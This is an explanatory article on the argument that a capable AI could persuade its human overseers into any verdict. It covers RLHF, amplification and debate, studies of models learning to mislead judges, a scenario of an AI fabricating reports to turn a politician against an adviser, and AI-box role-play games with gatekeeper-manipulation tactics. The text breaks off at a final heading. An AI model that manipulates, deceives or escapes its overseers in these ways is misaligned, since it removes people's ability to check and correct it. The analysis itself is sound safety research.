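# Could a capable enough AI talk its overseers into anything? The persuasion objection to AI oversight

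## What oversight schemes ask of a human judge

The persuasion objection is an argument in AI safety against relying on human judgement to supervise very capable AI systems. Most supervision proposals end in a human verdict. Somebody rates an answer, approves an action or picks the better of two arguments, and the developers then train the system on that verdict or let it act. The objection targets the person or group giving the verdict, called the overseer or judge. An oversight scheme is any procedure that turns the judge's verdicts into training signals or permissions.

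Developers ask for human verdicts because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often rewards behaviour that people don't want. But almost anyone can look at the egg and tell whether it came out right.

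Developers let programs check answers where they can. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for turning a raw language model into a useful one: imitation of examples, human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Human feedback matters most for tasks that no program can check, and it takes many people. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had been fired for using AI to do the work.

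### One proposal, three schemes

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to the software that runs a regional power grid, altering which districts lose power first when demand exceeds supply. The change is several thousand lines long, and the system has attached a note explaining why it is safe. An engineer has to accept or reject the change. Tests and simulations help her, but they cover only the emergencies that somebody thought to simulate, and developers can't wait ten winters to see how the grid performs before using the result to train the system.

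Approval-based training means training a system to produce outputs that an overseer rates highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developers have the system write two versions of the grid change, each with its note, and the engineer marks the one she prefers. After many such comparisons, they fit a second model, the reward model, to predict her choices, and then adjust the system until its outputs score well with the reward model. In the original experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and people took three to five seconds to judge each pair. A grid engineer would need much longer, but she too would choose after reviewing what the system produced, in her case the changes and their notes.

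That works as long as she can tell a good change from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the system to copy. She cannot perform others, such as a backflip by a robot with an unnatural body, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for her to find. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some of these tasks "beyond human scale", and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A grid-wide change by a system that has absorbed every fault log on record is probably another. Researchers devised amplification and debate so that a judge who may know less than the system can still supervise it, with AI systems as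 her assistants.

Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to many copies of a person or model, and then training a system on the result. The engineer splits the question of whether to install the change into smaller ones, such as whether it affects the timing of the circuit breakers and what the software does when a sensor stops sending data. She puts each smaller question to a copy of the current system, reads the replies and writes an overall answer. The developers train the system to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved system as her assistant. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the basic step as a human answering a question with access to a model. The engineer bases her verdict on replies that the system wrote, and she may never look at most of the code.

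In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. One system argues for installing the grid change and the other against, in short alternating statements. The first might claim that the change restores power faster after a line fault. The second might reply that the speed comes from removing a delay that stops two breakers from closing at once, and point to the line of code. If the first then answers that a separate device enforces the delay anyway, the dispute comes down to one setting on one device, which the engineer can check. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors, and Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The engineer gives her verdict at the end of the debate, based only on what the two systems said and what she could check herself.

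None of these schemes has a person judge everything, because human time is too expensive. Instead, developers train a model to imitate the judge and do most of the judging. In approval-based training, this is the reward model. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained a "human predictor" to split questions and combine the replies, and Irving's team proposed a similar substitute for debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine-made labels can be brittle or exploitable. The imitating model can also inherit the weaknesses of the person it imitates. If a certain style of safety note reliably wins the engineer's approval, the imitation will probably learn to approve that style too and repeat her mistake many thousands of times.

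Approval-based training is the only one of the three that developers are known to use in their products. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols, which include debate and amplification, in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. Even in theory, debate needs a sound judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. It lists "good human input" among the conditions that must hold before debate can give a system the right training objective.

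### Ignorance and persuasion

A judge can fail through ignorance. The engineer reads the grid change, cannot tell whether it is safe, and either says so or guesses. More time does not always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A judge can also be ignorant because there is too much to read. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, admits to barely looking at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. Such approval still differs from persuasion, because nobody has persuaded an engineer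 who approves a change without reading it.

A system can also persuade the judge. In this case, the engineer follows the note's reasoning, finds it convincing and confidently accepts an unsafe change. Persuasion in the broad sense means changing what someone believes or does through messages, whether fairly or unfairly, so a note that convinces her of something true also counts. Persuasion becomes a problem when the system can make her equally confident whether or not the change is safe.

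Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, asked whether humans would understand the debates and whether they would simply believe whatever they want to hear. To illustrate the first worry, they imagined a judge faced with a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics she has never seen. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, likewise says that judges might not be smart enough or might be too biased. A persuader could exploit such a bias, though the bias is not itself persuasion. Casper and colleagues distinguish more sharply between the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks and the possibility of misleading the evaluator. They class both problems as fundamental, meaning that developers could not fully solve either one without going beyond RLHF.

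A judge's error rate can help show whether she doesn't know the answer or is being misled. If she guesses between two answers, she will be wrong about half the time. If she is wrong much more often than that, something is misleading her. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval. The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They were wrong 42.9% of the time before the training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. The model's accuracy barely improved. When it was wrong, people accepted its answer 65.1% of the time after the training, up from 41.0%.

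The result is less clear-cut than those figures suggest. When Wen's team used a more general reward model, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, which is no worse than guessing. The judges also had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, so the misleading arguments worked partly because the judges lacked information. Lacking information and being misled can overlap in other ways too. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object itself. Viewers could not tell the difference because the images did not show depth, so training produced a false appearance of success without any argument being made.

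Still, the difference between guessing and being persuaded matters for training. If the engineer guesses, her errors fall on safe and unsafe changes alike. These errors slow the training down, but the developers can compensate by collecting more verdicts or letting her mark a case as undecided. If a certain kind of note persuades her, her errors all favour that kind of note, and training on her verdicts produces more of it. Collecting more verdicts from her then strengthens the effect. She is also unlikely to ask for help, because she feels sure.

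### The objection and its origin

According to the persuasion objection, a capable enough AI system could find messages that would lead any given overseer to any given verdict. Every oversight scheme that ends in a human verdict would therefore fail against such a system, no matter how the scheme divides up the questions or sets AI systems against each other.

The persuasion objection is a much stronger claim than that people make mistakes. It applies to an engineer with thirty years' experience on power grids as well as to a contractor who has never seen a substation, so better training for judges would not answer it.

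The idea is older than any of the schemes. Early writers on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human, asked whether people could safely confine such a machine if its only link to the world was a narrow line of communication. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in a 1993 essay that confinement would fail because a mind that thinks vastly faster than its keepers could give them useful advice that also happened to set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, began testing the point in role-played games called the AI-box experiments, in which a person playing the AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out. The confined AI in these discussions is usually misaligned, which means it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject.

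Critics also applied the argument to training schemes, where the AI would persuade a rater to give it a high score rather than persuade a keeper to let it out. The schemes' designers had recognised this risk themselves. In their paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained to maximise reported satisfaction might "effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings".

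Yudkowsky set out the argument in comments under Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). He imagined a system that outputs English sentences to an operator, who scores each one from 1 to 100. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the system aims only at a high score for its next sentence and cannot seize control of the scoring. He argued that it would still go wrong, because people evolved their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones among other human persuaders. He expected that ability to hold up only against a system that searches for persuasive sentences about as hard as a human does. But the system is useful because it searches for highly rated sentences harder than a person could. Yudkowsky concluded that if it searches hard enough, it will "break the brain behind it".

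Richard Ngo, the AI safety researcher who had written the post, replied that he thought he agreed with all of this, and that it was one reason he saw value in debate, which might raise the complexity of the arguments that people can reliably evaluate. He accepted that even debate would fail at some point. He hoped researchers would first use it to find an alignment method that scales further, but he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

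## The objection, premise by premise

The persuasion objection combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. For every overseer and every verdict, some message would lead that overseer to give that verdict.
2. A capable enough system can find that message with the information and computing power it has.
3. The channel lets the system deliver the message. The channel is everything through which the system can reach the overseer: the form, length, speed and number of its messages.
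4. Something leads the system to deliver the message, even when the verdict would be wrong.
5. Every oversight scheme rests on verdicts of this kind.

Therefore, no oversight scheme is reliable against a capable enough system.

A scheme is reliable in this sense if its verdicts depend on whether the system's output is good.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Premise 1 fails if the grid engineer rejects every change that shortens the delay between two breakers, whatever anybody writes to her. If premise 2 fails, a winning message exists but the system never writes it. If premise 3 fails, the system may be able to wear her down over six weeks of daily conversation, but she reads only one 300-word note and never replies. If premise 4 fails, the system has the ability to persuade her but doesn't use it, just as a locksmith could open most of the front doors in her street but nothing leads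 her to do it. If premise 5 fails, some scheme doesn't depend on the engineer's verdict alone. For example, a program that checks proofs might be able to veto the change even if she approves it.

Premises 1 to 3 also have to hold for at least one message in common, which would win the verdict, which the system can find, and which the channel allows. For example, the system might be able to find a winning speech while the channel allows only short notes, none of which would win. This matters in practice because developers can do little about the engineer's psychology, which determines which messages would win, but they decide which messages the channel allows.

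As worded, premise 1 is stronger than most uses of the objection require. A system in approval-based training gains nothing from a rejection, so it only needs to be able to win approval. The message that wins approval can also differ from one overseer to the next. This is harder when five reviewers read the same note, because it has to work on enough of them at once, and a line that flatters one may irritate another. The system avoids that problem if it can write to each reviewer privately. Even this weaker premise is open to doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that it is often hard to change people's ethical or political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument.

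### From existence to discovery

People often infer premise 2 from premise 1, but the existence of persuasive words does not show that anything could find them. For example, trevor1, a pseudonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that some combination of roughly 50 to 200 words should convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and added, "A superintelligence could generate this." With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible strings of 200 words. No computer could try them all, or test even one of them without a reader or a good prediction of how a reader would react.

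A system that has read a lot of human writing could rule out nearly all of those strings as gibberish. The safe is also a harder target than a person in one respect, because a wrong combination gives no hint of how close it was, while an engineer who scores each note from 1 to 100 shows the system whether it is getting closer.

In comments on Ngo's post, Yudkowsky compared this kind of search to computer hacking. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites the part of memory that controls what the program does next. An input that does this in exactly the right way might not turn up by chance before the end of the universe, but attackers find such inputs because they look for them on purpose. He thinks a search against human ratings would likewise find messages that work, even though nobody can say in advance which ones.

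The comparison supports premise 2, but an attacker can usually run a copy of the program at home, crash it and restart it as often as necessary, whereas no such copy of the engineer exists. She also remembers the last attempt, and a strange note may make her suspicious of the next one. If the developers have trained a reward model to imitate her choices, the system does have something like a copy of her, because it can try millions of notes on that model during training. Premise 2 is therefore easier to believe of the imitation than of the engineer, and a note that exploits a quirk of the imitation may not persuade her.

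### Strong and weak forms

How persuasive would a system have to be? One informal scale has five levels:

1. *Subhuman.* The system can explain a well-supported idea, but it persuades less well than a reasonably good salesperson or somebody close to you.
2. *Ordinary human.* It does about as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesperson at a local car dealership.
3. *Charismatic leader.* It matches the most persuasive people in history, who could give their followers entirely new goals.
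4. *Hypnotic.* It goes well beyond any human, but still has limits. It might tailor a great leader's appeal to each of millions of people, or get a person to do some things she would never normally do, by means that nobody can explain.
5. *Arbitrary behavioural control.* It can make a person do anything her body is capable of.

In its strong form, the persuasion objection holds that a capable enough AI could persuade anyone of anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records the claim that a mind both faster and better than a human's "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky came close to this claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suggested that a system much smarter than humans could probably get past them just by producing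 outputs that they look at.

The strong form needs level 5, or something very near it. This is easy to miss because engineers approve changes every day, and getting one to click a button takes far less persuasion than getting her to pick up an axe. But "any person" on "any matter" includes an engineer who knows the change will cut power to a hospital in January, and a colleague who has decided in advance to refuse. A level 4 system would fail with some of these people on some of these matters.

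A more moderate form covers most people on most matters. This probably requires level 4. Level 3 falls short because even the most charismatic leaders moved only some people, in some places and times, and met plenty of opposition. If the moderate form is true, some reviewers could still resist the system, but the developers would have to identify them from the reviewers' own verdicts.

The weak form requires only that a system persuade some overseer, often enough, on matters the overseer cannot check. Level 2 is enough for this, and level 1 may be. The small model that Wen and colleagues trained did not have a charismatic leader's powers of persuasion, but it still pushed hurried judges' error rate above one half. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) puts current systems above level 2 in written conversation. However, the effects faded substantially within months,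 and experienced salespeople or politicians might have done better than the people it tested.

Most recent papers assert something like the weak form. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. This is called judge hacking, which means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes further and calls judge hacking the default outcome of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters. However, its judges were AI models, not people.

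What counts as "often enough" depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a misleading note gets an unsafe grid change approved only once in a hundred tries. If the system can submit 200 such changes, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the first rejection leads the developers to investigate and switch the system off, the probability stays at 1%. The system may also be able to choose whom it tries to persuade. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would not have to win everybody over. It could cultivate many human allies, focus on those who make progress, and target the heads of AI companies early. Developers can make this kind of targeting harder by assigning reviewers at random.

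In his best-known remark about raters, Yudkowsky starts from the weak form and ends with a much stronger claim. He describes human operators in the MIRI list as "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", and adds that raters make regular, predictable errors, which a system trained on their ratings will learn. Those points are hard to dispute. He then concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

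In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant accepts that the reward model will be wrong in some places, and that people will lose something of value there, but asks why this should be lethal. The other replies that talk of systematic bias is technically correct but misleading. The first participant has a point about the argument as stated. Predictable errors show that a scheme will go wrong in a certain direction. Showing that it fails altogether also requires showing that the system will seek out the places where the errors are largest, and that being wrong there is catastrophic rather than merely harmful. Premise 4 is needed to establish the first of these.

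### Routes to a verdict

A system could get the engineer's approval in several different ways, and the premises are more plausible for some than for others.

The AI could give its overseer a sound argument. In its note, it correctly explains that a separate device enforces the breaker delay and tells her where to find the setting. Designers of every oversight scheme hope for this kind of persuasion. Sound arguments work much better for good changes than for bad ones, so her verdict remains reliable.

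Selected evidence is harder to deal with because every statement can be true. Suppose the system simulated 200 storms. The note describes 40 in which power came back faster and leaves out three in which two breakers closed at once. The engineer can check all 40 and find no mistake. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that a judge may verify the right claim and still accept an interpretation that the system chose. But if a change fails in every simulated storm, the system has no favourable results to select.

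A system that lies avoids that restriction because it can invent the results of the simulations. But a single check may expose the lie, so lying works best where the engineer cannot check or no longer bothers to.

Pressure and charm can work on her whatever the facts about the grid. The system might say that a storm is due tonight and delay will cost lives, praise her judgement, or tell her that every other reviewer has already signed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* includes romantic love, religious awe and intellectual superiority among the desires that a system could exploit. It cites people who have damaged their own lives under the influence of today's chatbots, but grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average. It is much less clear how well such methods would work on an engineer reading a note about breaker timing. Limiting the system to one plain note, with no conversation,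 would remove many of these methods.

The strangest route is a message that works like an adversarial example, which is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a neural network give the wrong answer. For instance, altering a few pixels in a photograph can make a classifier label it as a different animal. The human equivalent would be a string of words or sounds that produces a verdict without giving any reason for it. If such strings exist, they could take a system to level 5, because they would work even when there was nothing to argue, invent or admire. But researchers usually compute adversarial examples from a network's internal numbers or by testing it many times. Nobody has the internal numbers of a brain, and no engineer will sit through a million trials. The strong form depends far more than the weak one on this route or something equally exotic.

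Finally, the system can rely on trust it has earned by being right. If its last 200 changes all worked, the engineer may approve the next one after reading only the title. That is understandable, since Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the probability that the next change works at 201/202, or about 99.5%. But the formula assumes that the next change is the same sort of case as the others. A system that has behaved well 200 times in order to pass one bad change breaks that assumption, and the engineer couldn't tell this from the record of 200 successes.

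### The trusted adviser

The fullest account of this last route is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay by Cody Rushing, who has run tabletop exercises about how advanced AI might develop. In the essay's example, a busy politician's AI wants to convince them that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI tells the politician so in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot lately. The AI fabricates a think tank report in which the adviser's views on foreign policy prove consistently wrong. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it has.

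This happens over a month. The politician has a good reason to listen, because they once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The false claim looks just like the many surprising claims that turned out to be true. Half a dozen sources confirm it, but they all trace back to the same AI.

Rushing assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely, that it is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, and that nobody has taken precautions. Even then, Rushing claims only that such systems could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted adviser, and denies that they could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. The claim about people is close to the objection's moderate form, with a limit on what they could be persuaded of.

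A commenter on the essay doubted that persuasion was the issue. The commenter pointed out that human technical advisers also have agendas and often exaggerate threats from their own field. They have some influence, but politicians manage them, and democracies have survived it. Rushing answered that he had in mind systems at least as good as the best humans at both persuasion and decision-making. He added that they might not need to be that persuasive, because their influence would come mostly from earned trust and control over what the politician reads. The commenter replied that "persuasion" was then the wrong word for the problem, which was the temptation to defer to a competent AI on every question of strategy.

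The commenter is right that the AI needs little persuasive skill once the politician trusts it. A plain false sentence will do, and premise 2 becomes almost trivial because the AI hardly has to search for one. But the AI still changes the politician's beliefs through messages, which is persuasion in the broad sense, and the resulting verdict can be just as wrong. Developers could guard against clever rhetoric by shortening the messages or removing emotional language, but this would not help the politician, who needs a source of information that does not run through the same AI. The scenario therefore depends heavily on premise 3. The AI reaches the politician through staff, reports and email as well as its own conversation, a far wider channel than a single note to a grid engineer.

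### Hard cases for the definitions

Persuasion here covers messages that change what people do, as well as what they believe. The system would be persuading the engineer if it offered her a large sum for her approval or threatened to publish her private emails, even if her beliefs stayed the same, but not if it drugged her coffee. Some of the disagreement about whether extreme persuasion is possible comes from people drawing this line in different places. One commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. Someone who thinks only of talk may find the strong form absurd, while someone who includes blackmail finds it much less so. The distinction matters for premise 3, because a system that can only write notes has no money for bribes unless someone gives it access to some.

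A true argument that the judge can't follow is a more awkward case. Suppose the system has a correct proof, thousands of steps long, that the grid change is safe. If the engineer says she can't follow it and withholds approval, she has failed through ignorance. If she approves because the proof looks professional, her verdict is correct, but she would also have approved nonsense that looked equally professional. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, so by that definition she was manipulated even though the proof was correct. A practical test for manipulation is whether the same means would have won the judge's approval if the claim had been false.

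The nonsense may also be hard to spot. *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. A long sound proof and a long flawed one may look the same to the engineer. If she accepts both, the system can win with a falsehood. Rejecting both keeps her from being misled, but then the developers can't use any true claim that is too complicated for her to check.

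A system can also mislead her in good faith. It might weigh the evidence fairly, present the objections as strongly as the case in favour, and still be wrong in a way that neither it nor she can detect. It would then persuade her without manipulating her, and even a perfect lie detector would not catch the error.

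## The AI-box experiments

Premise 1 implies that some message would persuade even a person who has firmly decided to refuse. The AI-box experiments test something close to this. Yudkowsky began them in 2002, and a small number of people on internet forums have since repeated them. One person plays the confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI before the time is up, and otherwise the gatekeeper wins.

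Yudkowsky invented the game after having the same argument many times. Somebody would suggest building a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with a single line of communication to its programmers, and keeping it there until it convinced them that it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that it would convince them whether or not it was safe, and the other person would reply that they could always just say no. *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, describes his offer to settle the matter in a private chat channel. The other person could resolve beforehand to believe anything, however firmly, and would get $10 if he failed to talk his way out. When a reader asked what this could prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept saying they could not imagine any words that would convince them against their will, and he wanted to show they were wrong.

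### The rules

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players. The AI character may offer anything within the story, but the AI player may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper player in real life. The only real stake is a small sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Otherwise the AI player may lie and manipulate freely.

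Gatekeepers may resist however they like, including with bad logic or plain stubbornness, and may drop out of character. But they must keep talking, and under the protocol they lack some defences that a real overseer would have. The AI player decides the result of every test in the role-play, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and declare that it works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also decides alone, without consulting a committee or a friend.

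Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky said he did not want people to read the transcript and decide that it would never have worked on them. He thought they would find it harder to believe they were immune if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports playing three more games, after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him. Of those three gatekeepers, the one who gave in later explained that he had intended not to care about the money,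 because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

Justin Corwin played the largest set of games. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on a forum where many of the players met, he played the AI 26 times with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, unlike Yudkowsky, whose opponents had approached him. The entry reports that Corwin won many of the games but not all, and gives no exact score.

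A player called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. The winning gatekeeper found the game emotionally wrecking and did not plan to play again soon. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper answer every message with the letter "k" without reading it, or chat with other people during the game. Tuxedage banned both practices and won two games that September, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. The gatekeeper in the second, SoundLogic, had played before and lost $40 by giving in. The January gatekeeper read the log and confirmed that Tuxedage had kept to the rules.

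Many people then challenged Tuxedage, who accepted the two highest bidders, partly to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost to both. Tuxedage reported that one of them, Alexei, held out through two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had announced two more wins and put the overall record at three wins and three losses.

Very few players have published what they said. One exception is pinkgothic, who won as the AI and posted the log in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). The players had to rebuild part of the log from memory after the gatekeeper's computer restarted. Before the game, the gatekeeper had put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. He forgot to look at the clock and gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the deadline.

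In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being just as sure of winning. Datawitch planned to break character and refuse even a flawless argument for release. Ra, a housemate, played the AI by typing from another room and got the release after about four hours. When asked whether the same approach would work a second time, Datawitch said it would, and probably faster.

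| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, by 2008 | Three people | Offers in the thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Justin Corwin | 26 people | Not reported | Many releases, some refusals |
| Tuxedage, January 2013 | An earlier forum opponent | Not reported | Refused |
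| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | Not reported | Refused |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Refused |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | A second high bidder | Similar | Refused |
| Tuxedage, late 2013 | Two people | Not reported | Released twice |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | Tarwedge | None reported | Released |
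| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player gave up |
| A first-time player | Anonymous | Not reported | Refused |

### How the AI players won

Yudkowsky has given only one hint about his methods: he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Tuxedage gives more specific advice but leaves out the actual attacks. Tuxedage advises AI players to write a script beforehand, because they will have no time to think during the game. They should also set the pace, use arguments that the gatekeeper has never met, and make the gatekeeper sympathise with their character, as a good novelist would. Tuxedage doubts that any easy trigger works on everybody, so the AI player has to find out what works on this particular opponent. Tuxedage advises against playing with friends, partly because a friend already knows some of this and partly because the game can end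 the friendship.

In the game that pinkgothic published, the AI won by appealing to the gatekeeper's pity. The AI character complained that confinement was a form of sensory deprivation, then said it feared the programmers might already have erased its memory and restarted it. The gatekeeper had planned to use up the time by asking questions. But asking them drew him into the story, and he began looking for reasons to keep the AI confined when he could simply have refused. By pinkgothic's account, he gave in when he could no longer find any. pinkgothic thinks the argument would work on many people, though not on a strict consequentialist, who judges an act only by its results.

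Plans like this can also fail at once. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, Double describes threatening a gatekeeper with a program that would send revolting text for two and a half hours unless he released the AI. The program did not exist. The gatekeeper typed "Acknowledged." and waited. Double had no other plan and eventually gave up. The gatekeeper later guessed that the threat would have worked on about 15% of the forum's users.

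Players have described only recognisable forms of pressure, charm or argument, none of which resembles an adversarial example. The games are therefore evidence about what a skilled human can do with a lot of preparation and a willing listener, which is roughly level 2 on the scale of persuasive power. They do not directly support the idea that level 5 is possible.

### What a win is worth

Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that no words could ever move a person who had made up their mind. The games refute it, unless all the reported wins are fakes. Datawitch and pinkgothic's gatekeeper were both certain they would hold out, and could have won by being stubborn, but they gave in to an ordinary human. So the grid engineer's certainty that nobody could talk her into approving an unsafe change is only weak evidence that she is right.

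Not everyone gives in, since Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample, that score would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, because his policy was to play only people who favoured confining AI and could not imagine how it would persuade them, although he relaxed this for the large-stakes games. A commenter on Tuxedage's post suggested that being unable to see how anyone loses may be a good predictor of losing. Another wondered whether the forum's users, unlike most people, were too ready to take arguments seriously.

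The published games probably overstate how often AI players win, because a gatekeeper who gives in has a better story to write up than one who says no for two hours. Several commenters on Datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease". Tuxedage, who once called winning as the AI ridiculously easy, also wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly.

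Secrecy makes the wins harder to assess. Some readers suspect that gatekeepers gave in, or pretended to, because a win for the AI would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky's two expensive losses are evidence against a conspiracy, since a player with accomplices is unlikely to have arranged to lose those games. But a gatekeeper could have been half-hearted about winning without conspiring with anyone. One commenter sensibly proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether the AI player used bribery or an appeal to publicity. The check on Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic partly did this. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

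Gatekeepers seem to have been harder to persuade when more money was at stake. In the five games where the reported stakes ran to hundreds of dollars or more, the AI player won only once, and that gatekeeper had decided beforehand not to care about the money. Tuxedage's two later wins may have involved similar sums, so the pattern is suggestive at best. One commenter on Datawitch's post offered ten-to-one odds, staking between $10,000 and $100,000, that they could refuse any human player, and predicted that nobody would accept the bet.

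A gatekeeper guarding a real and dangerous AI would have far more than money to lose, and one who was sure that release would be a disaster would probably be harder to persuade than a gatekeeper in the game. But real stakes can also favour release. A real AI might be able to cure the gatekeeper's sick child, while a gatekeeper in the game knows that every promise is fiction. A cash bet also gives the gatekeeper in the game a reason to refuse even after concluding that release would be right within the story. A real overseer who came to think release was right would have no such bet to lose.

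All the gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a person and that letting the "AI" out would harm nobody. This may be the biggest difference from a real case. SoundLogic played out of curiosity about what sort of argument could possibly work, and a gatekeeper risks little by satisfying that curiosity when there is no AI in the box.

In one respect, though, the gatekeeper's task is easier than the grid engineer's, because the gatekeeper knows the winning answer in advance. The engineer has to judge each change, since some are good and the developers need her to approve those. If she rejected everything, which is the gatekeeper's best strategy, no message could mislead her into approving a bad change, but her verdicts would be useless for training. Games that allow blanket refusal therefore provide little evidence of how well she would tell good changes from bad ones while a skilled persuader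 argued for both.

Because of the rule about voluntary release, the results also understate what a real AI could gain. One first-time AI player faced a gatekeeper who acted like a government office, constantly checking with colleagues and announcing that some test was against the law. The tactic used up two hours and twenty minutes, and the game counted as a win for the gatekeeper, even though the AI had by then obtained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere.

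### Prisons and second thoughts

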